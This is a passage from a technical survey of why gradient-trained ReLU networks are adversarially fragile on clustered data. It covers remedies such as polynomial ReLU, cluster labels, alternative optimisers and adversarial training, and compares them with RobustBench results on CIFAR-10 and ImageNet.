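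*On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) offers indirect support from a network closer to those in the theorems, with two layers and 1,000 hidden neurons, trained on a subset of MNIST. The number of linear pieces near the data drops late in training, and does so earlier with stronger weight decay. In the paper's main experiments, robustness improves at a similar stage of training, but the weight-decay comparison did not measure robustness.

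None of these experiments separates perturbations inside the data subspace from those outside it, so they cannot show whether a gain comes from the leftover weights or from what the network has learned. Melamed and colleagues separated the two when testing the starting scale, but they tested the penalty only on their toy data.

Weight decay has a clearer effect in adversarial training. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) found that the choice of weight decay changed robust accuracy by up to about 7 percentage points, and accuracy on unmodified images by much less. The best value lies in a narrow range. In *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2021), robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.3% at a weight decay of 0.0003, 54.1% at 0.0005 and 49.7% at 0.0007. One reason for this sensitivity may be *robust overfitting*, in which robustness on new images declines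 as adversarial training continues. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) notes that too small a penalty may allow overfitting, while too large a penalty gives small weights that fit the data poorly.

Even in adversarial training, a weight penalty does not always keep a network robust. Fast adversarial training saves time by computing each perturbation in a single step, but the network may suddenly lose its robustness to stronger attacks. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), networks trained this way with an L2 penalty still lost their robustness later in training.

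## Changing the activation, the labels or the training algorithm

Smaller starting weights and L2 penalties shrink the random weights outside the data subspace, but they do not stop neurons from averaging cluster centres. Researchers have proved that either using a different activation function or labelling each training example with its cluster prevents this averaging when the clusters are orthogonal. Adam and adversarial training may also help, but the existing proofs for them cover simpler data.

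### Raising the ReLU to a power

Min and Vidal proposed a *polynomial ReLU*, or pReLU, with an exponent p ≥ 1. For inputs rescaled to length 1, the network computes

N(x) = Σ v_j · max(0, w_j·x)^p / ‖w_j‖^(p−1).

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU network without biases. For larger p, each neuron's ReLU output is multiplied by cos^(p−1) of the angle between x and w_j. At p = 3, a neuron whose weight vector is 60 degrees from the input outputs a quarter of what it would in the ReLU network. Multiplying all the weights by a factor a still multiplies the network's output by a², as in the ReLU network.

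The cosine factor also changes the direction in which neurons turn during the alignment phase. If the training points are the exact cluster centres, a positive neuron turns towards

Σ y_q cos^(p−1)(μ_q, w_j) · μ_q,

where the sum runs over the centres that activate it. Suppose that two positive centres activate a neuron, and that its cosines with them are 0.8 and 0.6. With p = 1, both centres pull equally, so the neuron turns towards their average. With p = 3, the pulls have weights 0.64 and 0.36. Their sum lies closer to the first centre than the neuron does, so the neuron turns towards that centre. With p = 2, the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, the sum points exactly along the neuron, and the neuron does not turn. The exponent therefore has to be greater than 2.

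With exact centres and sufficiently small starting weights, a positive ReLU neuron near its class average stays near it. Min and Vidal's alignment theorem shows that for p ≥ 3, a positive neuron near the average instead moves away from it, while a neuron near a single positive centre moves closer to that centre. The theorem covers only neurons near these directions, so it does not show that every neuron reaches a centre.

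### Why the exponent replaces the thresholds

In a ReLU network, one neuron per centre is not enough for the best robustness, because the neurons also need negative biases. A pReLU network needs no biases. Consider the classifier

F_p(x) = Σ₊ max(0, μ_q·x/d)^p − Σ₋ max(0, μ_q·x/d)^p

for inputs and centres of length √d. At a positive centre, its own term is 1 and all the others are 0. An attack can lower μ_q·x/d from 1 to 1 − a for this centre and raise it from 0 to b_r for each negative centre r. The output reaches zero when

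(1 − a)^p = Σ b_r^p.

If p = 1, many small increases b_r add up. With d = 10,000 and 13 negative clusters, setting a and every b_r to 1/14 is enough, which gives a perturbation of length about 27. If p = 2, the right-hand side depends only on the total length of the increases, not on how the attacker spreads them. The shortest perturbation then has a = ½ and length √(d/2), or about 71. If p is above 2, spreading the increases weakens the attack, so the shortest perturbation raises only one b_r and its length is still about 71.

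Min and Vidal proved that, for every p ≥ 2, F_p has a critical radius of √(d/2) at new inputs, compared with √(d/K) for the averaging classifier F. The result requires the same noise condition as the result for F. It concerns only the formula for F_p and does not establish whether training finds this classifier.

### Experiments with the polynomial ReLU

Min and Vidal also trained networks with p = 3 in their experiment with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions, in which a ReLU network learned the two class averages. In the p = 3 networks, each neuron that contributed much to the output pointed at a single cluster centre, and every centre had at least one such neuron. These networks were close to a multiple of F_3, whose theoretical radius is 22 for these data, and they withstood much larger perturbations than the ReLU network did.

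For a test on images, they trained 500-neuron networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. They subtracted the average training image from each image and rescaled the result to a fixed length. Images of the same digit then usually had large positive dot products, while images of different digits had small or negative ones, so the digits roughly resembled the clusters in the theory. They trained the networks with Adam for 50 epochs, using ordinary rather than tiny starting weights.

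Robustness to attacks that change every pixel by a small amount increased with p, and accuracy on unmodified images was slightly higher than with the ReLU. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits. Their outputs varied in more directions than those of the ReLU network, which suggests they separated some patterns within each class. The pReLU networks were also more robust when they had to recognise all ten digits, a task with no merged classes. The benefit on MNIST may therefore have a cause other than the one in the theory.

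The last experiment used Caltech256, a collection of photographs in 256 object classes. Min and Vidal merged the classes into ten groups of unrelated classes. A ResNet152, a deep network pretrained on ImageNet, turned each photograph into features that clustered by object class. On these features, pReLU networks with 2,000 neurons were more accurate and more robust as p increased.

### A proof that training finds the robust classifier

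Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow with p > 2 finds a nearly optimal classifier on orthogonal Gaussian clusters. During a certain period of training, the largest difference between the network and F_p over all inputs is at most of order σ². The robust radius at almost every new input is then at least √(d/2) minus a term of order σ^(2/p)·√d. For p = 3, if the largest difference is 0.0001, the radius is at least about 0.52√d, compared with the upper bound of 0.71√d.

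The proof needs several assumptions:

- The noise σ is small, and the training set has the same number of examples from each cluster.
- Training minimises the squared error instead of the logistic or exponential loss.
- The starting weights satisfy |v_j| = ‖w_j‖ and have a scale of order σ^(8K).
- For every cluster, at least one neuron whose output weight has the cluster's sign starts clearly closer in angle to that centre than to any other centre of its class.

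The third condition requires starting weights far smaller than those used in practice. For K = 10 and σ = 0.1, they must be about 10⁻⁸⁰, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Random starting directions also fail the fourth condition, which requires a gap between the nearest centre and the next that does not shrink as d grows. For random directions, this gap is at most of order 1/√d. In the paper's experiments, training from random starts still found the robust classifier. In the earlier simulation with d = 2,000 and 20 clusters, where ReLU and tanh networks were fragile, a network with p = 3 was nearly optimal.

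The starting scale still matters with a pReLU. Tight clusters lie close to a K-dimensional subspace, and Min and Vidal confirmed in an experiment that large starting weights outside it can leave the network fragile. The pReLU prevents averaging across clusters, while small starting weights limit the weight left outside the subspace. Neither change requires the user to know which cluster an example belongs to.

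### Training on cluster labels

Li and colleagues kept the ReLU and changed the labels. Their network has one output per cluster,

f_j(x) = (1/h) · Σ_r max(0, w_jr·x),

where each output has its own h neurons and no biases. The softmax function turns the k outputs into probabilities, p_j = e^(f_j)/Σ_i e^(f_i), and training minimises −ln p_q for an example from cluster q. To predict the original label, one compares the total probability of the positive clusters with that of the negative ones.

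The derivative of this loss shows why averaging stops. An example from cluster q pulls the neurons of output q towards it with weight 1 − p_q, and pushes away the neurons it activates in every other output j with weight p_j. Two positive clusters both attract a positive neuron when the labels are binary, but with cluster labels one attracts it and the other repels it.

The theorem makes the same assumptions about the data and the starting weights as the paper's theorem on averaging. After at least order k⁸/η steps, every neuron satisfies

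w_jr = λ · μ_j/d + (an error much shorter than 1/√d),

with λ at least of order ln k. The resulting binary classifier is accurate and has a radius of order √d at almost all new inputs.

The size of λ matters because the softmax takes over the role of the thresholds. With d = 10,000 and 13 clusters per label, and ignoring errors in the weights, a perturbation spread over all the negative clusters flips the label at length 27 when λ is close to zero. The exponentials are nearly linear in that case. At λ = 3 the length needed is about 56, and at λ = 10 the shortest perturbation that flips the label has length 71, which is the maximum.

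A network can fit the cluster labels without being robust. Li and colleagues construct a network in which the weight vector for each cluster is that cluster's centre plus the sum of all the centres in its class. This network predicts the cluster labels with almost no loss, yet a perturbation of order √(d/k) flips its binary label. Robustness in the theorem therefore also depends on the implicit bias of gradient descent, which with cluster labels is towards learning the centres separately.

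The researchers trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, using either all ten labels or the two merged classes from their test for averaging. The network trained on ten labels was more robust to Euclidean attacks on the binary task. The same was true on the synthetic clusters and in the comparison of odd and even MNIST digits.

These experiments may understate the benefit because they compute the binary answer by adding the raw outputs of five classes and subtracting those of the other five, without the softmax. For ideal neurons on the synthetic data, with d = 3,072 and ten clusters, this gives a radius of only √(d/6), or 23. Averaging gives 18, and comparing total probabilities would give 39 once λ is large. On real images, the finer task may also teach the network other useful features, so the gain there need not come from separating averaged centres.

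The drawback of this method is that someone has to label the cluster of every training example. Li and colleagues cite related evidence from object recognition, where annotating the parts of each object improved robustness.

### Optimisers that measure steps differently

Gradient descent belongs to a family of methods called *steepest descent*. Each step makes the change to the weights that lowers the loss fastest among all changes of a given size, and the methods differ in how they measure that size. Gradient descent uses Euclidean length. *Sign descent* uses the largest change to any single weight, so it moves every weight by the same amount, up or down. Coordinate descent uses the sum of the absolute changes, so it can change one weight at a time.

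*Flavors of Margin* (Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues, 2024) extended the maximum-margin theorem to the whole family of steepest-descent algorithms. With infinitely small steps, any direction that the weights approach is again a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem, but the problem now uses the norm that defines the algorithm's steps.

The theorem doesn't cover perturbations of the input, but we can compare two networks under the new margins. We use 26 orthogonal centres, 13 for each label, with each centre on its own coordinate. In one network, each neuron responds to a single centre, and in the other, each neuron averages the centres in its class. The networks have the same width and no biases, and we give each the best balance between its layers.

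| Algorithm | Norm in the margin | Margin of averaging relative to single centres |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Euclidean length | 3.6 times |
| Sign descent | Largest absolute weight | 13 times |
| Coordinate descent | Sum of absolute weights | 13 times |

On these data, the other two margins favour averaging even more strongly than the Euclidean one. But training may end at a KKT point that does not have the largest margin, and the early steps can affect which point it reaches. In experiments on data labelled by a small "teacher" network, Tsilivis and colleagues switched from gradient descent to another algorithm just after the network had fitted the training data. The switch changed test accuracy much less than using coordinate descent from the start did.

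### Sign descent and Adam on three clusters

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which sign descent separates clusters that gradient descent averages. The data form three round Gaussian clusters in the plane. In one setting, the negative centre is at (−0.375, 0) and the positive centres are at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The proofs assume unlimited data, fixed output weights and a loss of −q, where q is the correct-label output.

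Gradient flow moves every neuron onto the horizontal axis, which is the average direction of the two positive centres, and the decision boundary is the vertical line x₁ = 0. Sign descent from small weights splits the positive neurons between the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). In a very wide network, the boundary is then 3x₁ + |x₂| = 0, which bends around the negative cluster.

The paper does not compute robust radii, but they follow from the geometry. The shortest distance from any of the three centres to the boundary rises from 0.225 to 0.308. The largest possible value is 0.335, half the distance between a positive centre and the negative one.

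The difference comes from the second, vertical coordinate. If a positive neuron points slightly upwards, the two positive clusters' contributions to its vertical gradient almost cancel, leaving a small upward update. Gradient descent therefore takes a small vertical step, while sign descent changes the vertical weight as much as the horizontal one, so the neuron soon points diagonally. This depends on the noise, because without it many neurons have no vertical gradient. In the paper's analysis of noise-free clusters, the boundary under sign descent was closer to a straight line.

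Adam without momentum is the same as sign descent, apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Standard Adam also seems to behave like sign descent for most of a typical run. When Tsilivis and colleagues trained networks on two MNIST digits, Adam first increased the margin associated with sign descent. It began to increase the Euclidean margin only after the loss had fallen below 10⁻⁷, long after accuracy had stopped changing.

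Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks with standard Adam on finite samples from the three clusters and again found a bent boundary. Test accuracy was 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points higher than with gradient descent. They also trained networks to separate the digit 0, marked with a red patch, from the digits 1 and 2, marked with a green one. When they swapped the colours in the test images, accuracy was 86% with Adam and 67% with stochastic gradient descent. Adam relied less on the simplest feature in these experiments. However, none of them used adversarial perturbations, and the theorems do not cover many orthogonal clusters.

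Sign descent could also make a network less robust outside the data subspace. If all the data lie on the line through the origin and (2, 1), every gradient for a first-layer weight vector is a multiple of (2, 1), but a sign step is a multiple of (1, 1), which does not lie on that line. The part of each weight vector outside the subspace can therefore change during training, and may grow. Only weights on coordinates that are zero in every input are sure to keep their starting values.

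### Adversarial training

Adversarial training perturbs each training input within a radius r to raise the loss as much as possible, then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs. On orthogonal clusters, its effect should depend on r, because the averaging network classifies perturbed examples correctly only up to a radius of about √(d/K). A smaller r need not lead training away from that network. With a larger r, the averaging network cannot fit the perturbed examples. Any network that does fit them is more robust at the training points, but this does not prove that gradient descent finds one.

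Li and colleagues mention *feature purification*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li's theory of how adversarial training works. According to this theory, ordinary training leaves small, dense mixtures of features in the hidden weights, and adversarial training removes them. Allen-Zhu and Li assume that each input combines a few features, so their result does not directly apply to clusters with one centre per input.

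*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed results for linear classifiers. It studies adversarial training by steepest descent with infinitely small steps. If a linear classifier can fit all the perturbed inputs, training converges to the one with the smallest norm, using the same norm that the algorithm uses to measure its steps.

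Robustness at new inputs depends partly on whether this norm suits the attack. Suppose the attacker can change every coordinate by up to ε and the true classifier depends on only s of the d coordinates. The paper's bound on the robust error then contains a term proportional to ε√(sd) for the Euclidean norm and to εs for the sum of absolute weights. For d = 10,000 and s = 4, these terms are proportional to 200ε and 4ε. Gradient descent can therefore need many more examples than coordinate descent. For Euclidean attacks, the bound for the Euclidean norm has no factor of √d. In the paper's experiments with deep networks, the choice of algorithm mattered more as the perturbations grew.

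Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, removed the assumption of tiny steps for logistic regression under attacks on every coordinate. Gradient descent with any constant step size converges to the direction with the largest margin on the perturbed data. The error in the direction shrinks like (ln ln t)/(ln t), which is still about 0.19 after a million steps. In one two-point example, this expression gives the error exactly in the limit. The loss can also behave worse than in ordinary training. For any number of steps, there is a dataset on which the loss stays above a fixed positive value throughout those steps, and the loss may keep rising again no matter how long training lasts.

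Neither paper's theory can explain a large robust radius on the cluster data. If half the clusters have each label, every linear classifier has a robust radius of at most √(d/K) at at least one centre. If the perturbation radius r is larger than this, no linear classifier can fit the perturbed centres, so the assumption behind both convergence theorems fails.

### Building the clusters into the classifier

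Another approach is to separate the clusters before assigning labels. Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure*, studied networks in which a router sends each input to one or more smaller networks. They proved that, in a regression task, this design can find hidden clusters that an ordinary network fails to detect. They did not study adversarial perturbations, so any gain in robustness is speculative.

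Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, instead fit a Gaussian distribution to each class. Their classifier gives class i the score

−(x − μ_i)ᵀ Σ_i⁻¹ (x − μ_i) − ln det Σ_i + 2 ln π_i,

where μ_i is the mean of the class, Σ_i its covariance matrix and π_i its share of the data. The class with the highest score wins. The gap between the two highest scores, together with the means and covariances, gives a formula for a radius within which no perturbation can change the answer.

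If the classes are equally common, have the same round shape and have means that are all equally far apart, the formula gives an input at a class mean a radius of half the distance between two means. On orthogonal cluster centres this is √(d/2), the best possible radius. The method needs one Gaussian per cluster for this, so if several clusters share a label, someone has to identify those clusters first.

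Images do not form Gaussian clusters, so the researchers fine-tune a pretrained network to make its features more nearly Gaussian, and apply the classifier to those features. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true feature distribution and the fitted mixture is at most ε, the share of inputs with a guaranteed radius falls by at most √(ε/2). A divergence of 0.02 therefore lowers the share by up to 10 percentage points, and a divergence of 2 or more makes the bound useless.

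On CIFAR-10, the classifier was 90.1% accurate on unmodified images. Its reported certified accuracy was 78.2% for perturbations of length 0.5 and 40.5% for length 1, compared with 60.2% and 39.5% for the best of the earlier methods in the comparison. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy at length 1 was 45.7%. A method that first removes noise with a diffusion model reached 67.0% but took about 13 times as long per image.

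The image results are weaker than mathematical guarantees. Converting a radius in feature space into one for the image depends on how fast the features can change as the image changes, and the researchers estimate this rate by sampling. Their feature network had also gone through adversarial training, so the comparison does not show how much of the robustness comes from the Gaussian classifier.

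## How far the theorems describe deep networks and real images

The result that training approaches a maximum-margin direction extends to many deep networks, but the theorems on fragility cover only two-layer networks. Real images fit the assumptions of the fragility theorems roughly at best.

### What extends to deeper networks

The maximum-margin theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky holds for homogeneous networks of any depth. As Vardi and colleagues note, these include fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without biases. The extension by Tsilivis and colleagues to other steepest-descent methods also holds at any depth. A bias in any layer after the first, including the output layer, breaks homogeneity. A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, has a similar effect. Networks with skip connections, called residual networks or ResNets, are standard for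 images. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) described their implicit bias as not well understood.

Cai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks*, proved a version for many of these networks. As the weights grow, the network's deviation from a homogeneous one has to grow more slowly than its output. The loss also has to fall below a threshold that depends on this deviation. From then on, a modified margin increases under gradient flow and the direction of the weights converges. If the network is also smooth enough, the limit is a KKT point of the maximum-margin problem for the leading term,

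f_H(θ; x) = lim f(rθ; x)/r^M as r → ∞,

where M is the order at which the output grows with the weights. In a block that computes h + max(0, Wh), the second part gains an extra factor of r when all the weights grow by r, so only that part survives in the limit. The margin problem therefore concerns a network without its skip connections.

The result covers VGG networks, and ResNets and DenseNets without batch normalisation. It excludes networks with normalisation layers or softmax attention, including the usual ResNets and transformers. The smoothness condition for the KKT part also excludes the plain ReLU. Convergence may also be extremely slow. For an 18-layer ResNet, M is 18, and the bound on the relative gap between the modified margin and the true one shrinks like (ln t)^(−1/18). Halving this bound requires ln t to grow 260,000-fold. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue that the slow convergence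 they proved for two neurons is unlikely to disappear in larger networks, since the same pair of neurons could arise inside one.

The fragility theorems for clusters and nearly orthogonal points do not follow from the margin result alone. In a homogeneous, fully connected network of any depth, the first-layer weights at a KKT point satisfy

w_j = Σ_i λ_i y_i g_ij x_i,

where g_ij is the derivative of the output at x_i with respect to the input of neuron j. With two layers, g_ij is v_j if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, so it never changes sign from one training point to another. The proofs need this, because it makes one direction, the label-weighted sum of the inputs, push all the positive neurons down and all the negative ones up. With three layers, the same neuron may raise the output at one input and lower it at another. There seems to be no corresponding theorem for deeper networks,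 although the four-layer network in Min and Vidal's simulation was fragile on clusters too.

The argument about data in a subspace extends more easily. Write a deep network as h(Wx), where W contains the first-layer weights and h stands for all the later layers. At an input x₀ in the data subspace, the off-subspace part of the gradient is Ŵᵀg, where Ŵ is the part of W that training never changes and g is the gradient of h at Wx₀. Neither g nor anything training does depends on Ŵ, so Ŵ is still random and independent of g. If its entries have standard deviation β and there are ℓ unused directions, the gradient has length about

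β‖g‖√ℓ.

With two layers, ‖g‖² is the share of active neurons, which is the formula in Melamed and colleagues' theorem. In a deeper network, training can enlarge ‖g‖, so the later layers may amplify the leftover random weights. As with two layers, a steep gradient alone does not prove that a short perturbation exists.

The calculation assumes a fully connected first layer. A convolutional filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights, and small patches of photographs vary in all 27 directions. Training can therefore change the weights in all of these directions, even if whole images lie close to a subspace.

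### Do images form nearly orthogonal clusters?

The theorem of Frei and colleagues requires the cosine between any two of k cluster centres to have magnitude below about 1/(10k), or 0.01 for ten clusters. Class averages of images are unlikely to meet this condition in pixel space. Raw pixel values are never negative, so the average images of different classes have positive dot products, usually large ones. Subtracting the overall average image does not help. If the k clusters are equally common and their centres have equal length, the centres then add up to zero, so the average cosine between them is −1/(k − 1). This is −0.11 for ten clusters, and its magnitude exceeds 1/(10k) for every k.

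Averaging can still reduce robustness when the theorem no longer applies. Suppose all the cosines equal −1/(k − 1) and half the clusters have each label. The two class averages then point in opposite directions, so the averaging network is exactly linear, and its radius at the centres is √(d/(k − 1)). Half the distance between two centres is √(dk/(2(k − 1))). With d = 3,072 and ten clusters, these are 18 and 41, so the averaging network still achieves less than half of the possible robustness. Li and colleagues kept the cosines in their synthetic experiments just inside the theorem's limit, so those experiments do not test such data.

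Learned features, such as the CLIP features of CIFAR-10 images, fit the cluster assumption better. Li and colleagues describe a deep network as a feature extractor followed by a shallow classifier, with the averaging happening in the classifier. How much an attacker must change an image to move its features by a given distance still depends on the extractor, which this description doesn't address.

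The theory also applies only when several clusters share a label. Li and colleagues merged classes to meet this condition, but ordinary CIFAR-10 networks learn all ten classes separately and are still fragile. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists an ordinarily trained network whose accuracy falls from 94.78% on unmodified CIFAR-10 images to 0.0% when an attack may change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. Averaging across clusters could explain this only if each class itself contained several clusters, such as different breeds or poses.

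By a rough estimate, any two classes that the network has to tell apart would need about 60 nearly orthogonal clusters in total for averaging to explain fragility to changes of 8/255. Changing 3,072 colour values by that amount gives a perturbation of length 1.7. Colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about a quarter of their range, so this length is about 7 on the √d scale. The averaging classifier's radius, √(d/K), is below 7 only if K is above about 60. One could test whether such clusters exist by grouping the images within each class and measuring the angles between the groups' centres, then check whether neurons combine the groups. Without such evidence, averaging is only a possible cause of fragility in ordinary tasks, although it has been proven to cause fragility in merged ones.

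### Universal perturbations of image networks

Both mechanisms predict universal perturbations, and deep image networks have them. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found that a single, nearly imperceptible perturbation could make a state-of-the-art network misclassify most natural images. Perturbations computed for one network worked well on others. This transfer fits the cluster mechanism, in which the perturbation's direction depends on the data, whereas leftover random weights would give each network its own direction.

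*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha and colleagues, 2019) computes one perturbation for each class as a linear function of the network's weights, without training data. The attack fooled ImageNet networks on 34% to 51% of images and transferred across models. Either mechanism in the two-layer theory would allow a perturbation to be computed from the weights alone, because the weights left over from initialisation give the off-subspace perturbation directly and the learned first-layer weights are combinations of training inputs. The transfer between models is again better explained by the learned part of the weights.

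Neither result shows that the perturbations point from one class average towards another, as the cluster theory predicts, and this seems to be untested. A simple test would be to measure the cosine between a perturbation and the difference between two class averages. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with that difference, so a cosine of 0.05 would be clear evidence of a connection, even though the class difference would account for only 0.25% of the perturbation's squared length. To support averaging as the main cause, the cosine would have to be much larger, or the class difference would have to work nearly as well as the best universal perturbation of the same length.

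Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* that small universal perturbations exist if the decision boundary curves in the same way along directions shared by many inputs, and they found such directions in deep networks. But the averaging classifier's boundary is flat along the direction of attack. Measuring the curvature of deep networks' boundaries along differences between class averages would therefore show whether these differences are among the curved directions they found.

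### Predictive but fragile features

In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. They found that networks learn these features alongside robust ones. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the robust features make more sense to people, while the non-robust ones look like noise and artefacts.

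The two accounts are compatible on clustered data. The class average is a predictive but fragile feature, the individual cluster centres are robust features, and the training set contains both. The theorems also explain why gradient descent learns the fragile one. The accounts differ over whether the data alone determine which feature a network learns. One can test this by changing the learner and keeping the data fixed. On clusters, the nearest-neighbour rule and networks with a polynomial ReLU are robust with the same examples and labels, so the data alone do not make fragility unavoidable. For photographs, the corresponding evidence would be a learner that reaches ordinary accuracy and becomes robust without training on perturbed images.

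### Too few parameters

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that, under certain assumptions, fitting the training data with a network whose output changes slowly with the input takes many more parameters than fitting the data alone. On this account, networks are fragile because they are too small. Li and colleagues describe an earlier construction in which a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly, but robust classifiers require an exponentially larger class of functions.

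Robustness may require many parameters, but on the clustered data that Frei and colleagues study, having many parameters is not enough. For d = 10,000 and k = 26, a robust network exists with only about 260,000 parameters, regardless of the number of training examples, yet gradient flow does not find a robust network at any width.

The entries on RobustBench fit this combination. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* reports robust accuracies of 58.50%, 63.38% and 66.10% on CIFAR-10 for three networks of increasing size, all adversarially trained with 100 million synthetic images. The ordinarily trained network with 0.0% robust accuracy has the same architecture as the middle one. Larger networks were therefore more robust once the training method had changed. To separate the two causes, one could widen a network under ordinary training and under adversarial training, keeping the data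 the same. If having too few parameters were the only cause, both versions should become more robust.

### A preference for simple rules

Harshay Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that gradient descent tends to learn simple features and that this makes networks less robust. Li and colleagues see averaging as a form of this *simplicity bias*, because the averaging network is close to linear. On this view, the training-based account is a special case of simplicity bias, with a proof of which simple rule the network learns and how fragile that rule is.

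Data that no linear classifier can separate could show whether the fragility comes from averaging itself or from the nearly flat boundary. Suppose every centre μ has a partner at −μ with the same label, and centres from different pairs are orthogonal. Both class averages are then zero, and no linear classifier can separate the classes. With very small starting weights, each positive neuron is active at one centre of every positive pair and turns towards a combination such as μ₁ − μ₂ + μ₃.

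If a wide network contains all these sign combinations equally often, and later training preserves the neurons' directions, its radius at the centres is √(d/2), the best possible. The neurons still combine many centres, but the effects of small input changes spread across those centres partly cancel because the signs differ between neurons. This calculation ignores noise and assumes the positive and negative neurons have equal total strength. If trained networks proved robust on such data, the simple boundary, rather than averaging itself, would be the cause of fragility on ordinary clusters.

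### Features that share neurons

A network may need to represent more features than it has dimensions, in which case their directions cannot all be orthogonal. This is called *superposition*. If feature i has strength a_i and a direction v_i of length 1, then reading out feature j gives

a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_i·v_j).

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that interference between features stays manageable on natural inputs, where few features are active at once, but that an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally. It points out that ResNet-18 computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 dimensions.

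Li and colleagues see a similar effect in work by Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues, who found that single neurons in CLIP encode several unrelated concepts and used this to generate misleading images. One image showed a cat in the sun with elephants behind it and a sign in front, and CLIP gave the label "dog" a probability of 65%.

An averaging neuron also responds to several features, so both accounts predict that attacks work by combining small amounts of many features. The accounts differ on why features share neurons. In the superposition account, they share because the network lacks room to separate them. But a network for 26 clusters in 10,000 dimensions has room to keep every centre separate, and training from small weights still combines them. Even 1,000 directions in 512 dimensions can overlap very little, with a root-mean-square pairwise cosine as low as 0.03.

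*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found about twice as much interference in non-robust models as in robust ones, and suggests that adversarial training had rearranged the features. If so, training affects how much the features overlap. A more direct test would be to widen the layers while keeping the task and training method fixed. As the layers grow, interference caused by their narrowness should fade, leaving any caused by averaging.

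### Robust image classification in 2026

Adversarial training works on clusters when the perturbations are large enough. Li and colleagues applied it to their ten synthetic clusters, for which the averaging radius is 17.5 and the best possible radius is 39. Of the training radii they tried, 40 gave the most robust network. Its neurons tended towards single cluster centres, though less clearly than those of the network trained with cluster labels, which was also slightly more robust.

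Adversarial training is also the basis of the best results on images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. The table gives averages in per cent, with the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Images and permitted change | Models | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy lost on unmodified images |
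|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 98 | 87.5 | 53.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean length 0.5 | 20 | 91.8 | 76.4 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 38 | 66.6 | 32.1 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 8.5 |

The Euclidean row is the closest to the theorems, but its perturbations are shorter than the radius √d/8 that counts as robust in the theory. Their length is 0.5 in pixel units, or about 2 on the √d scale, while √d/8 is about 7 for these images.

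The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, from 2024, correctly classifies 73.71% of test images under adversarial changes of up to 8/255, compared with 44.04% for an adversarially trained model from 2018. The best figure for CIFAR-100 is 42.66%. These models fail on more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images and more than half of CIFAR-100 images, either because an attack succeeds or because they misclassify the unaltered image. Yang and colleagues found that the CIFAR-10 classes are separated, so overlap between classes is unlikely to explain the failures on that dataset.

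Much of the progress comes from additional data. The five highest-ranked CIFAR-10 models all use 50 to 300 million synthetic images. In *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, a network trained with 20 million synthetic images reached 67.73%, while a somewhat deeper network listed without synthetic images reached 57.09%. The theorem on clusters shows no such benefit from more examples under ordinary training, but it does not cover adversarial training.

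Defences based on other principles have mostly done badly on the same leaderboard. *ClusTR*, which builds clustering into training, has 91.03% accuracy on unmodified images and 0.00% under attack, so encouraging clusters does not by itself make an image classifier robust. A method that penalises the curvature of the loss did better, with 38.50% accuracy under attack. Stronger attacks have also lowered some published figures. *MeanSparse*, which adds an operation to the best adversarially trained network, scored 75.28% in the standard test but 73.10% against an attack adapted to it. The lower score is slightly below that of the network it was meant to improve.
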